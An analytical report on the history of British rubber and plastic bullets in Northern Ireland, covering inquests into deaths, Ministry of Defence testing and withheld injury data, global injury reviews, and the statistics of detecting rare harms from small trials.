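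The regiment in Derry had its own written procedure, and Reel compares the two. The regiment's version let soldiers aim at the ground a metre in front of a crowd "or" directly at the rioters, and left out the conditions on direct fire. Hepper could not explain the omission. The same document did warn that soldiers in difficulty tended to use the baton gun as a personal weapon against troublemakers at close quarters, and it stated firmly that the round was for use against crowds, not individuals.

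The soldiers' evidence suggests that the warning was accurate and had little effect. Soldier B, a baton gunner, did not remember any training in bouncing the round or any minimum range, and thought he was supposed to aim at the chest. Soldier C remembered being told to bounce it, but said this didn't work because people could see the round coming and dodge it. So he fired straight at them, from the waist and without warning, including at people who were running away. He thought a hit at close range would "sting". Soldier D had practised in a shed on targets about 30 metres away.

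Some of this was disobedience, or training that soldiers had forgotten after fifty years. But Soldier C had a practical reason for not bouncing the round. A crowd can see a slow projectile coming and dodge it, and a soldier facing stones will want a shot that works. Soldiers in that situation are likely to break a safety rule that makes the weapon less useful, and range trials with stationary targets would not have revealed this problem.

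### Ten per cent of shots

For the Friel inquest, a forensic scientist, Geoffrey Arnold, spent a week firing rubber bullets from the type of gun the regiment had used and from a later one. He wanted to hit artificial skulls at various distances and compare the damage with Friel's injuries, but he rarely hit them. At 3.7 metres, one of two shots struck the target. At 20 metres he hit once in 13 shots, and at 25 to 30 metres he fired for a day and a half without a hit. Just over 10% of the 66 rounds he fired struck any part of a human-sized target.

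Arnold's tests probably make the weapon look somewhat worse than it was, because he couldn't get the original propellant and had to reuse the few original rounds he had. But the soldiers also found the weapon inaccurate. Soldier C said that only a rare and lucky shot hit what he aimed at. The inaccuracy also had basic causes that better ammunition would not have removed. The gun's designers had built it to lob tear gas, so it had no proper sights for direct fire. The round fitted loosely in the barrel and came out without any spin to steady it, so it tumbled.

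Arnold also measured the energy of two of his shots as they left the gun and at 20 metres. One dropped from 452 joules to 207, and the other from 304 to 223. The shot that started with about 50% more energy arrived with slightly less, presumably because it spent more of its flight side-on to the air. A soldier could not know how hard the next round would hit. (Reel's percentages for these shots contain errors, but the figures in joules are clear.)

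The poor accuracy also undermines the rule about bouncing the round. To hit the ground a metre in front of somebody 20 metres away, a kneeling soldier has to point the gun only three degrees lower than for a direct shot. Arnold said the weapon was not that precise. Reel concluded that at this range it made little difference which instruction the soldier followed, since the round went off in the general direction of aim. It might hit the ground early and rise to head height, as the Porton Down surgeon had warned in 1972, or it might hit someone in the chest. Mark Mastaglio, a forensic scientist instructed for Soldier B, added that a bounce took little energy out of the round, although reducing its energy was the main practical reason for bouncing it.

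### Skulls in a laboratory

The US Army tested the rubber bullet too, by firing it at human skulls at a range of speeds. Britain received the report in April 1972, the month Rowntree died, and had the full account by October. It gave three distance bands for a direct hit on the head:

- up to 63 feet (19.2 metres): very hazardous, with serious head injuries possible;
- from 63 to 240 feet (19.2 to 73.1 metres): hazardous;
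- beyond 240 feet: relatively safe, though the round could still injure an eye.

The British minimum range of 20 metres falls almost exactly at the edge of the first band, so it prohibited firing in the most dangerous band but allowed it in the next. The regiment put the weapon's effective range at 30 to 40 metres, so a soldier who followed every rule about distance was still firing at a range the Americans called hazardous for the head. According to the December 1972 instructions, they only restated existing guidance, so the 20-metre rule may be older than the American report.

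Mastaglio criticised the Americans for using dried skulls, which are less elastic than living bone, and for hitting the same skulls repeatedly, so some may have been weak before the shot that broke them. Both faults would make the round look more dangerous than it was. The bands also leave out ricochets, and Irish Legal News' *NI Coroner's Court*, reporting Hepper's evidence at another inquest, notes that they related to adults and not children, which may have made the round look safer.

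Other measurements suggest that the Americans were broadly right about the danger. A wound ballistics textbook that Mastaglio cited gives about 120 joules as the level for severe injuries, including skull fractures. At 20 metres, Arnold's two shots had a little over 200 joules. A Porton Down graph shows nearly 300 at that distance, and one from the Royal Small Arms Factory, a government arms works, shows 400. The factory's figure looks too high, because the round had only about 400 joules when it left the gun, but even the lowest figure is well above 120. Better skulls might have moved the boundaries between the bands, but would hardly have shown that a hit on the head at 20 metres was safe.

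### Thomas Friel, and what counts as a death

It took 51 years and three inquests to establish that a rubber bullet played a part in Friel's death. His brother Seamus told the people giving first aid that Thomas had fallen down stairs, because he was afraid soldiers would come to the hospital and arrest Thomas, who already had a suspended sentence for being drunk and disorderly. The hospital recorded a fall. Seamus later told the surgeon about the rubber bullet, but the surgeon wrote that the clinical findings did not show which account was correct.

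The soldiers' statements were not much more reliable. Reel found that the Royal Military Police had added to them times and other details that the men could not have known. Soldier B claimed to have picked out a leading rioter and hit him with a single aimed shot at 25 to 30 metres, although his officer could see only about 20 metres that night. Reel rejected this account as an attempt to justify the shot afterwards.

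The first inquest, in 1974, returned an open verdict. In 2013 the Attorney General ordered a new one, partly because a pathologist, Dr Shepherd, had reported a fracture on the right of the skull that looked as if a rubber bullet had caused it, according to the High Court judgment on the Judiciary NI website. Shepherd had misread the photographs, and the fracture was on the left. In 2021 the coroner decided that a stone had caused the injuries, The Irish News reported. The High Court quashed those findings in 2023 because it found that Soldier B had not received a proper warning about his right not to incriminate himself.

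At the third inquest, in 2024, two pathologists disagreed about what had caused Friel's head injuries. Crane thought a blow from an object was more likely than a simple fall, because the shoulder usually protects the side of the head when somebody falls sideways. Benjamin Swift thought a fall was more likely. The brain was bruised on the side opposite the fracture, which typically happens when a moving head stops suddenly against the ground, and the bone had cracked but not shattered, whereas a small projectile might have shattered it. Neither ruled out the other's explanation. Reel accepted Swift's, and found on the balance of probabilities that a rubber bullet hit Friel, that he fell at once, and that he died because his head struck the ground. Reel could not say how the bullet had made him fall. Friel had been drinking, and the road was covered in stones and bottles.

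If that is right, the bullet caused a death without breaking the skull. Laboratory tests that fire at skulls cannot detect this kind of harm, because they leave out circumstances such as the man's drunkenness and the road.

The case also shows how easily rubber bullet injuries can go unrecorded. If Friel had recovered and his brother had kept to the first story, the hospital's notes would have described a man who fell down stairs. Nobody knows how many of the injured told doctors something similar. The count of three deaths is more reliable, because unexplained deaths are investigated, but it still depends on whether to include someone who was hit by a bullet and died from the resulting fall. Including Friel seems reasonable, because a weapon fired at people on a hard road will make some of them fall.

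### Why 3% is not the risk of being killed

The most cited worldwide figures on injuries from rubber and plastic bullets come from *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017). The review covers 26 studies published between January 1990 and June 2017, selected from 3,228 citations. These studies described 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities. The risk of permanent disability depended heavily on where the projectile hit. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 limb injuries caused a permanent disability.

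The review counted 53 deaths among 1,984 injured people, which is 2.7%, rounded to 3% in the review. It includes only people who were hurt badly enough to need treatment and who reached a doctor who kept records and published them. Most people who are hit don't meet all these conditions, and those with only bruises are the least likely to.

The death rate in Northern Ireland depends heavily on whether it is calculated per recorded casualty, per person hit or per round fired. If a tenth of the 33,000 rounds in the surgeons' period hit somebody, roughly Arnold's result, about 3,300 people were hit. That fraction is a guess, since a crowd is easier to hit than one person. The two deaths were about 2.2% of the recorded casualties, 0.006% of the rounds fired and, if the guess is right, 0.06% of the people hit. Only the first percentage is close to the figure in the review.

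The 3% figure also depends on which studies are included. Haar and colleagues included an Israeli study of fatal injuries, in which all 17 people had died. Without it, the share of deaths falls from 2.7% to 1.8%. Another study covered 154 people with eye injuries, all permanently disabled, who account for more than half of the 300 disabilities. Without it, the disabled share falls from 15% to 8%. Many of the projectiles were also not baton rounds of the kind used in Northern Ireland. Bullets with a metal core or other metal parts caused 237 of the 300 disabilities.

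The review by Haar and colleagues is good evidence that these weapons kill and blind people, and that hits to the head and eyes cause much of the harm, though they say their data do not allow a precise estimate of how common deaths and injuries are. The review also found eight studies that linked injuries to firing distance or reported shots from closer than the intended range, so what happened in Derry was not unique to the British Army.

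*Kinetic Impact Projectiles*, a follow-up report by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, records 2,190 injured people, at least 12 deaths and 941 permanent disabilities. Compared with the organisations' previous report, the share of deaths fell from 2.7% to about 0.5%, while the share of disabilities rose from 15% to 43%. Because the two shares moved in opposite directions, they are poor evidence of whether policing became safer. They probably changed because the new studies concentrated on eyes, which made up 72% of the injuries, compared with 16% in the previous report.

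A more useful rate would come from recording the shots fired and tracing what happened to each person. The US National Institute of Justice describes a study that did this, using nine years of records from 11 American sites to measure significant injuries after police fired projectiles during arrests. Even rates per shot are hard to compare between settings, though. Andrew quotes American police data on bean bag rounds, which are small cloth bags of lead shot, showing four deaths in 623 firings. That is one in 156, about 120 times the rubber bullet's rate of one in 18,611. Part of the gap may come from the projectile, but an officer making an arrest shoots at one nearby person and usually hits, while many of the Army's rounds hit nobody.

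### Projectiles in use now

Recent evidence is strongest on eye injuries. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (Fierz, 2024) lists 36 known eye injuries since 1980 from rubber scattershot, which releases a burst of small rubber pieces from one cartridge. Eleven of the first 30 ended in blindness. Fierz, an eye doctor in Zürich, relied on press reports, archives and personal contacts because Switzerland has no reporting system and a 2021 attempt to gather data from clinics failed. In the 1980s some patients invented cover stories, as Seamus Friel had done for his brother, because insurers refused to pay and employers disapproved of protesters.

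Swiss officials set safety limits on the assumption that a projectile would penetrate an eye at 0.06 joules per square millimetre, a figure Fierz traces to experiments on dead rabbits' eyes in the 1960s. The standard Swiss projectile delivers 0.039 at its minimum range of 20 metres, which seemed comfortably below that level. But an eye can go blind without being pierced, for example through damage to the retina, as any eye doctor would have known. Later experiments on eyes from dead human donors put a 50% risk of the eyeball rupturing at 0.036, slightly below what the projectile delivers. The exact level depends on the projectile's shape and size, but these results remove the apparent safety margin.

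For the larger single projectiles, the newest evidence consists mostly of case reports and news. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets* (2026), a paper on test dummies for chest impacts, mentions dozens of chest injuries during unrest in Los Angeles in 2025. It still defines the weapons as "non-lethal" ones that incapacitate people without permanent injury, shortly before describing two deaths from rubber projectiles in China in 2008. The College Fix's *UC Berkeley report* (2026) says Berkeley counted 203 injuries from crowd-control weapons at American protests between June 2025 and May 2026. That total includes injuries from tear gas and other weapons, so it is a poor measure of harm from projectiles alone. Morrissey's *Immigration officials misused weapons hundreds of times during protests, report finds* (2026) covers improper use by American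 immigration officers. Reports of close-range fire also continue, including Associated Press' *Israeli rights groups report a surge of Palestinian inmates being shot* (2026), which describes the groups' concern about guards firing rubber bullets at prisoners from short distances.

According to ABC News' *What to know about the weapons and tactics* (2026), United Nations guidance now warns that bouncing rounds off the ground can increase the risk of serious injury, whereas the British Army believed in 1970 that it reduced the risk. Neil Corney, an arms researcher who helped draft the guidance, said that the foam rounds French police use are considered safer than rubber bullets fired from shotguns but "in certain circumstances, can kill". He also said that injuries fell in Spain after the authorities replaced rubber bullets with foam rounds. This is encouraging evidence that a better projectile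 helps, but he gave no figures, and he credited training and guidelines as well as the new weapon.

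## How warnings were held back and the rubber bullet was replaced

The Ministry of Defence was already collecting evidence of injuries six months before Francis Rowntree became the first person killed by a rubber bullet. On 20 October 1971, the deputy director of the Chemical Defence Establishment at Porton Down wrote a note on the casualties the bullets were causing. The Ministry official who prepared for Richard Moore's case in 1977 listed this note as one of the three papers a court would most likely want.

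More evidence emerged over the next decade. It usually reached an office in the ministry or at Army headquarters but seldom reached the soldiers who fired the weapon.

### The surgeons' letter

The clearest early warning came from the doctors at Belfast's Royal Victoria Hospital who had treated the 90 patients, and who sent their findings to Porton Down's Medical Division on 17 August 1972. They wrote that a soldier with a baton gun might know a lot about weapons and still not realise that this one "can kill and blind and seriously injure many organs" (quoted in McGurgan, 2022, *An Inquest into the Death of Master Stephen Geddis*). In the same month, a defence minister assured Parliament that experience had confirmed the test results.

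The doctors also wanted to publish in the *British Journal of Surgery*, but a scientific adviser to the ministry told them that this would not be in the public interest, according to BBC News's report of evidence at the Rowntree inquest. The Irish Times' *Rubber bullets trialled on sheep before used on NI streets, inquest told* reports a motive suggested by the family's barrister, Fiona Doherty, who was arguing one side of the case but working from documents. She said that an adviser to the Army's commander in Northern Ireland had visited the hospital and raised concerns about bad press, and that the military did not want to highlight the round's disadvantages.

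The doctors had found that 80% of the patients they admitted had injuries to the head and neck. (The Irish Times gives 80% as the share of all injuries, which doesn't fit the 54% in later summaries of the study. A higher figure for admitted patients makes sense because they were the worst hurt.) Porton Down could not have learned this from its tests on sheep, because the shots Hepper described to the inquest were aimed at the abdomen and chest.

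The secrecy was only partial. A minister gave Parliament the main figures in June 1973, and the article came out in 1975. Journals are slow, so the adviser may not be to blame for the whole delay. But the Army also withdrew the rubber bullet in 1975, so most surgeons first read about the injuries it caused as it was going out of use.

In October 1973 an MP called Tope asked whether the defence minister had studied the surgeons' report. Mr Blaker replied that he was "aware of the report" and satisfied that rubber bullets had "their legitimate place" among the Army's weapons (Hansard (1973)). He didn't mention any of the report's findings or make the reasonable argument that rubber bullets were still preferable to rifle fire, despite the 17 disabled patients.

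### What the soldiers knew

Officials at first advised that the likelihood of serious injury was "very small", but later accepted that rubber bullets could seriously injure or kill at up to 50 metres, well beyond the 20-metre minimum range. BBC News reports that by December 1972 the Army had acknowledged in documents that rounds caused very serious injuries when they hit the head or face.

Hepper found no sign that anybody warned the soldiers. At the Rowntree inquest he said he had seen nothing about soldiers receiving advice or training. At the inquest into the death of Stephen Geddis, the ten-year-old killed by a plastic bullet in 1975, he could identify only one piece of guidance that had reached them, the card setting out the rules of engagement. Sergeants may have passed on warnings that don't appear in the paperwork, but the soldiers' own evidence also suggests that they weren't warned.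 The soldier who thought a close hit would "sting" was on patrol in Derry nine months after the surgeons wrote their letter. According to the findings on the Judiciary NI website, he had never seen a round hit anybody on the head, and he believed the gun was for use against anyone who did not comply with his instructions.

The Irish Times reports that in November 2017 Brian Sherrard, the coroner in the Rowntree case, found that the soldier who shot the boy had no training with the weapon and did not know that it could kill. Sherrard said that without training the soldier could not judge whether to use lethal force. The Army also issued the gun for use inside vehicles so low that soldiers had to crouch, although its designers expected them to stand and hold it at waist height.

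Sherrard also held that the ministry should have known by April 1972 that rubber bullets could do serious harm. He cited the sheep tests, which had raised many concerns, and a test four months before Rowntree's death in which the bullets severely damaged three of five skulls. The skull test is weaker support for this finding than the sheep tests or the ministry's own papers from 1977. The dates suggest that it was part of the American work, and Britain received the interim report on that work only in the month Rowntree died.

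Trevor Veitch, who commanded the battalion, told the inquest that serious rioting had begun at midday that day and that somebody had thrown at least one blast bomb, as BBC News' *Francis Rowntree* reports. He described the rioters as well-organised youths aged between 10 and 18. This explains why soldiers needed an alternative to the rifle, but it also makes the lack of training harder to excuse, because the commanders knew that many of the people facing the guns were children.

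### Richard Moore's £68,000

In early 1977, Richard Moore's court case against the ministry nearly forced the test papers into the open. The ministry's barrister valued his claim at about £50,000, though a jury might have awarded as much as £100,000. Fuller, the official in charge, thought a judge was unlikely to let the ministry withhold the most important papers. If there were overriding reasons to keep them secret, he wrote, the ministry would have to pay Moore "whatever compensation he asks, without argument". He also set out a cheaper plan, which was to fight the case and settle only if Moore's lawyers started asking about the tests. Two weeks before the trial, they had not asked and no longer had time to do so without a postponement.

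The ministry settled for £68,000, about a third more than the barrister's estimate and well below the worst case, so the amount alone doesn't show that it was paying for silence. The internal papers are better evidence of that. They include a warning that a trial would expose the problems with the round and make later claims harder to fight, according to BBC News. Officials also had worries unrelated to the bullet's safety, The Irish Times reports. Ireland was suing Britain at the European Court of Human Rights over the treatment of detainees, and SAS soldiers had crossed the border into County Louth.

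When the papers became public in 2013, the ministry said that it greatly regretted Moore's blinding, that it had paid compensation, and that "lessons have been learned". The statement, as BBC News quotes it, does not name any of the lessons. The ministry did not accept that the soldiers had acted wrongly, since the papers indicated that one of them had fired a single round believing that lives were in danger. It also pointed out that anyone defending a claim would consider how a court might see it. That is fair, but a defendant who expects to lose because of its own safety tests has usually learned something that other people need to know.

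### A more accurate round

By the time of the settlement the Army had stopped using rubber bullets. It had authorised a long-range plastic round in July 1972 and a medium-range one in March 1973, and plastic bullets had fully replaced rubber ones by the end of 1975. In November 1976 a minister explained that plastic was "inherently more accurate, particularly at longer ranges" (Hansard (1976)). In 2013 BBC News gave a different reason, that officials had judged plastic rounds less likely to cause lasting injury.

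A more accurate round should injure fewer bystanders, and fewer heads if soldiers aim at legs, but it may also do more damage to whatever it hits. The medium-range round that the Army settled on was a PVC cylinder weighing 135 grams, 100 millimetres long and 37 across. It left the gun at about 64 metres per second, so it carried about 276 joules (½ × 0.135 × 64²), roughly 30% less than the last rubber version. Spread along the side of the cylinder, that is roughly 0.07 joules per square millimetre, but on the end it is 0.26. Rubber bullets tumbled and often landed side-on, while the plastic ones flew straighter and tended to land end-first. Andrew's *Less Lethal Projectiles* attributes the injuries from plastic bullets to these end-first impacts.

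Plastic bullets killed 14 people in Northern Ireland, ten by blows to the head and four by blows to the chest. In 1983 Laurence Rocke, an emergency doctor at the Royal Victoria, compared the surgeons' rubber bullet patients with a similar number of people hit by plastic ones. According to Andrew's summary, plastic bullets tended to be deadlier when they struck the skull, while rubber bullets hit more people in the face and did more damage to lungs. Which round was safer may therefore depend on whether one counts deaths or disfigured faces. Data from hospital patients can't show how often either round did harm per shot, for the same reasons as in the surgeons' original study.

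An Irish government paper published by CAIN (1981), an archive on the conflict, documented 47 plastic bullet injuries, 28 of them (about 60%) to the head. According to the paper, these were only about a quarter of the people injured in the period and included some of the more serious cases, so the share of head injuries in the whole group was probably lower. Even so, 28 head injuries is a lot for a weapon that soldiers were supposed to aim at the lower body.

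Metress (1987), in *The Anatomy of Plastic Bullet Damage and Crowd Control*, concluded that the new plastic round was more dangerous than the old rubber one. Metress also examined all 16 deaths from both rounds up to that time and found that most of the victims had been shot, against the rules, from much closer than the supposedly safe distance. Some of the gap between the death rates that Rezende-Neto and colleagues reported for plastic and rubber may therefore come from how soldiers and police used their guns in the 1980s rather than from the round itself.

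Men of the 1st Royal Anglian Regiment, who tried the medium-range round before it replaced the rubber bullet, predicted that "if we are honest with ourselves" there would be many occasions when soldiers fired it directly at people from close range. In Derry, 8 Brigade considered it potentially lethal at less than 50 metres. The Anglian soldiers thought it too powerful to be a simple replacement and wanted it kept for cases where rubber bullets had already failed, but the Army made it a simple replacement anyway.

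### How thoroughly the ministry tested plastic

The same minister who praised the plastic round's accuracy told Parliament that it had gone through "a full range of ballistic and safety tests" before it entered service. Porton Down did more work on plastic than it had done on rubber, but it is doubtful that it did that work before the round entered service. In July 1973, four months after the authorities had approved the medium-range version, Porton Down reported that it could not estimate the effect on the head and face. A study of head injuries a year later found that an end-on hit on the most vulnerable part of the head caused a severe fracture at anything above 40 metres per second, and the round left the gun at 64. The minister's claim is easier to defend if he was dating the round's service from 1975, when it replaced rubber.

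The 1973 report also made seven recommendations. The first was to find out who was likely to be hit, at what age and at what range. Hepper saw no evidence that anyone had acted on them.

An analysis that Porton Down sent around the ministry in the same month predicted a death rate for the plastic round, which nobody seems to have done for the rubber bullet. It estimated that if soldiers aimed the long-range plastic round at a person's navel from 35 metres, about one shot in 5,000 would cause a rapidly fatal skull injury. By then soldiers had fired more than 40,000 rubber bullets, with two recognised deaths. The comparison is rough because the estimate assumes that every shot is aimed at somebody, while many rubber bullets hit nobody, and because it concerned the more powerful of the two plastic rounds. But the figures available inside the ministry gave no reason to think that plastic would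 kill less often, and surgeons later reported a rate of one in 4,000, close to the prediction. The estimate was for adults, and Hepper accepted that the risk to a child would be higher.

In February 1977 Hugh Jenkins, the MP who had asked about the sheep, questioned the ministry again, this time about how it evaluated injuries from plastic bullets (Hansard (1977)). An American government agency had found that blows of more than 90 foot-pounds (122 joules) were likely to do severe damage, and Jenkins said that plastic bullets delivered between 110 and 210 foot-pounds over their working range. The minister, Mr Duffy, had not heard of the finding, but he was satisfied that British investigations had been "fully adequate" and said that the permitted range kept the risk of injury to a minimum. Six months later the director of Porton Down's establishment wrote to the ministry's lawyers that his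 staff had "never sought to disguise" that the plastic round could kill people even when soldiers obeyed the rules.

### The bounce rule and Stephen Geddis

The plastic round's greater accuracy was of little use to soldiers who had to bounce it off the road. The Porton Down surgeon had advised against bouncing the rubber bullet in 1972, and the scientists took the same view of the plastic round. By the middle of 1974 the Army's own trials unit agreed. It recommended aiming at the feet between 20 and 50 metres, and higher if debris could send the round up to head level. In September the ministry's Northern Ireland division, MO4, wrote a strongly worded letter against bouncing rounds. The division warned that if a bounced round seriously injured somebody, a soldier could end up in court and the Army could be accused of firing accurate weapons "in an indiscriminate manner".

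The Army in Northern Ireland still relied on bouncing rounds off the ground to slow them down. Scientists at Porton Down answered that the loss of speed was too small to make a hit on the head much less dangerous, and that bouncing wasted the work done on accuracy. An official history written in 1982 describes the scientists as "increasingly exasperated". The estimate of one death in 5,000 shots did not account for bouncing.

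In January 1975 the Army issued the White Card, a new set of rules covering both rubber and plastic bullets. It instructed soldiers, in capital letters, to fire at the ground in front of the crowd whenever possible. The card did not mention children, although the Army had said in its manual since 1971 that baton rounds were not acceptable for use against them.

On 28 August 1975 soldiers were clearing a barricade beside the Divis flats in west Belfast while a group of children and teenagers threw stones at them. A corporal shouted a warning and fired one plastic bullet, after which the group ran into a courtyard where local children played football. A few minutes later a teenage soldier, known at the inquest as SGM15, stepped out from behind a wall, fired once into the courtyard without warning and stepped back. The round hit Stephen Geddis on the right side of the head from about 50 metres,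 and he died two days later. McGurgan, a judge sitting as coroner, found that nobody was attacking the soldiers at that moment, that the boy posed no threat and that the shot was unjustified.

McGurgan also found that SGM15 had probably bounced the round, as the White Card required. One pathologist, Jack Crane, thought a direct hit was more likely because the fracture was so severe, while two others thought a bounce and a direct hit equally likely. If McGurgan was right, the boy's death differs from Rowntree's and Friel's. The soldiers in Derry had ignored the bounce rule, but SGM15 seems to have followed it, and the scientists had been warning for years that following it made a hit on the head more likely.

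The coroner put much of the responsibility on the ministry. He thought SGM15 had probably not appreciated how lethal a bounced round could be, because the ministry had not told its soldiers what it knew. He also thought a proper instruction would have greatly reduced the risk to children. In December 1975 the Army reversed the rule and told soldiers to aim directly at selected people's lower bodies instead of bouncing the rounds. Hepper accepted that the boy's death had contributed to the change. It is unclear what else was new by December, since the scientific advice was at least a year old.

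SGM15 challenged the findings in the High Court, arguing, among other things, that the coroner had wrongly treated the shot as lethal force, when he had used *non-lethal* force with an "accidental and regrettable lethal outcome". If the label "non-lethal" had determined how much justification a soldier needed, people would have had less legal protection from a plastic bullet than from a rifle, even when the plastic bullet killed them. Colton (2024), in *An Application by SGM 15 for Leave to Apply for Judicial Review*, refused permission for the case to proceed, holding that the coroner was entitled to find the shot unjustified because the soldiers were not under attack, SGM15 gave no warning and he had not assessed the risk to the people in the courtyard.

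Colton contrasted this with the death of Brian Stewart, a 13-year-old also killed by a baton round. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted the Army's account that about 150 people were attacking the soldiers, and that several missiles struck the corporal and jerked his aim as he fired at a leading rioter. The Commission decided that the force was no more than absolutely necessary.

### Doctors without data

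By 1982 a committee of doctors was advising ministers on how dangerous plastic bullets were, but the ministry was not giving it the reports it needed of what the rounds had done to people in Belfast and Derry. The Pat Finucane Centre's *Plastic bullets* quotes the correspondence. In May, a few weeks after a soldier's plastic bullet had killed 11-year-old Stephen McConomy in Derry, the committee complained about how little it heard of the circumstances of deaths and serious injuries. It had repeatedly said that its advice would need revising in the light of experience, and it now felt "thwarted". A former scientific adviser to the Army's commander in Northern Ireland suggested that the reports were withheld because people feared that the committee, if it had the facts, "could make a decision concerning the use of baton rounds". The correspondence also includes an admission, in a July letter,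 that "our excuse for not providing them with data … is wearing thin".

The doctors had only newspaper and journal reports to comment on, while Porton Down fired plastic bullets at pigs. The Pat Finucane Centre, which campaigns for victims' families, argues that a properly informed committee might well have recommended a ban. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the argument gets some support from an insider who thought an adverse decision likely enough to explain the missing data.

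According to a 1984 memo, anything over 50 joules could be lethal, and the plastic bullet had 216. The 50-joule figure was a worst case, for blows to the heads of children and elderly people, so four times that energy would not necessarily kill a healthy adult. But the files also contained press cuttings about children with head injuries.

The police had been firing plastic bullets from a new gun for two years without medical clearance. Declassified UK quotes a 1984 document suggesting that a belated medical assessment might be "an unnecessary waste of time". If the gun failed the assessment and the Army could not use it, people would ask embarrassing questions about why the police already did. Once a product is in use, the officials responsible for it can feel that they have nothing to gain from a safety test and would face a scandal if the product failed.

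Families waited much longer than the committee for information. Paul Whitters, 15, died in 1981 after a police officer shot him with a plastic bullet in Derry. According to a medical report in his file, a metal seal from the cartridge had probably flown with the round and affected the injury. The authorities knew of this opinion by 1982, but his family did not obtain the last pages of the file until October 2022.

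### The rounds that flew too fast

In the 1970s the ministry set a speed limit of 70 metres per second for plastic bullets, which it judged to be the best balance between safety and effectiveness. Some rounds made in 1994 exceeded this limit. The National Archives' *Plastic Baton Rounds*, a set of answers that officials prepared in 1997 for awkward questions, gives an unusually frank account of how the ministry handled the problem.

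Samples of the rounds had passed their tests after manufacture. In January 1996 a report indicated that some of the rounds were too fast, but the ministry's technical staff left them in use. They considered the tests behind it inconclusive, because some had not followed the standard procedure and the others were very small. The report also included a medical opinion that the extra speed would not significantly affect how many people were seriously hurt, or how badly. The staff then tested the 1996 batches and found them within the limit, and the ministry withdrew the 1994 rounds in April 1997.

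In the meantime, soldiers and police had fired 8,336 plastic bullets in 1996, almost all of them from the 1994 batches. They fired about 6,000 of these during the confrontation over an Orange Order parade at Drumcree that July. The share of fast rounds was about 10% in the first tests and 33% in later ones.

The medical opinion was probably right about most of the fast rounds. Most flew at 70 to 72 metres per second, and a round at 72 carries only about 6% more energy than one at 70. The fastest, at 76, carried 18% more. A fast round also hits higher than the soldier aims, which matters more with a weapon whose safety depends on missing the head. Even so, the ministry had a respectable case for waiting. Its decision to keep the problem among technical staff is harder to defend. Other government departments heard about it only in March 1997, 14 months after the report. Officials drafted a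 promise to consult everyone concerned in future, but marked it for use only if a questioner pressed the point.

One of the questions they anticipated was whether the rounds then in use were safe. The suggested answer was that they were "designed to inflict a temporarily disabling blow", under strict guidelines and by trained people. That avoids both yes and no, and like the official definitions of "non-lethal" it describes an intention. The briefing also noted that medical approval was not a requirement for using plastic bullets, although officials had consulted independent doctors. (Independent medical review is now part of how Britain approves such weapons.)

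### The ministry's case, and the next projectile

The same briefing gives the government's fullest case for baton rounds. Rioters in Northern Ireland often had petrol bombs, and soldiers and police found it hard to get close to them because the riots were large and terrorists might attack. The other methods they had tried had generally worked less well. The government considered plastic bullets "not ideal", but better than live ammunition or hand-to-hand fighting.

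Much of this argument is persuasive. According to Fuller's minute, 152 shots in ten days had hit the building at the guard post where a soldier blinded Richard Moore. Gunmen were also known to use stone-throwing crowds as cover, so soldiers there could hardly walk out and make arrests. But soldiers could have been told that the round could kill and still have used it, so the need for such a weapon was no reason to withhold its injury figures from them or from the doctors advising on it.

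Officials said in 1997 that they were pursuing a new design. In March 2005 the Northern Ireland Policing Board agreed to replace the L21, the last version of the plastic bullet, with the soft-headed attenuated energy projectile. Soldiers and police were soon firing it, which disappointed campaigners who had hoped that baton rounds were being phased out. The independent Police Ombudsman monitors how the police use the new round, but Rights and Security International's *2005 Report on Plastic Bullets* objected that nobody independent was monitoring the Army's use.

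## What a short test can and cannot rule out

Porton Down's tests in 1970 were hurried, but a few more months of testing would probably not have produced a single death. Detecting rare harms takes more trials than most laboratories can run, and the number needed is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a product has the same small chance *p* of doing harm. The chance that one use is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* uses in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once needs enough trials to bring this down to 5%:

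(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a harm that happens once in 1,000 uses, that is about 3,000 trials.

Reversing the same arithmetic gives the rule of three: if *n* trials produce no harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can claim only that the death rate is below about 3%, at the same level of confidence. The rule works best for more than about 30 trials. With fewer, it sets the limit slightly too high. After ten trials without harm, for example, it gives 30%,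 but the exact limit is 26%.

"95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean series would occur at most one time in twenty. The limit is an upper bound, and statisticians disagree about how to estimate the rate itself from a count of zero. One standard method adds half a harmful trial and half a harmless one to the data, which after 1,000 clean trials gives a rate of about 1 in 2,000. Another adds one of each and gives about 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Porton Down's scientists could have drawn on their experience with the wooden round, no matter how few animals died in the rubber bullet tests.

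*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits adds to the rule's pessimism. Suppose testers look for ten kinds of harm in 1,000 trials and find none. The limit for the whole group is 0.3%, the same as for each harm alone, because no trial produced any of them. Adding the ten separate limits would give 3%.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions match those of use, and that testers recognise the harm when it occurs. Ten shots at one sheep are not ten independent trials, because if the sheep is unusually tough, that affects every result. Shots at the chest provide no evidence about eye injuries. Testers can also miss harms, as a count based on hospital notes would have missed Thomas Friel. Missed harms are easier to allow for, at least in theory. If testers notice only one harm in four, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 12/*n*.

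### Two deaths in 33,000 rounds

The Belfast surgeons' report, as a minister summarised it in Hansard (1973), set two deaths and 40 other substantial injuries against 33,000 rounds fired. If those rates were right, this is how many comparable firings a test would have needed:

| | Death | Substantial injury |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 1 in 16,500 | 1 in 825 |
| Firings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | about 49,000 | about 2,500 |
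| Chance of seeing one in 100 firings | 0.6% | 11% |
| Chance of seeing one in 238 firings, the total for 1970 | 1.4% | 25% |

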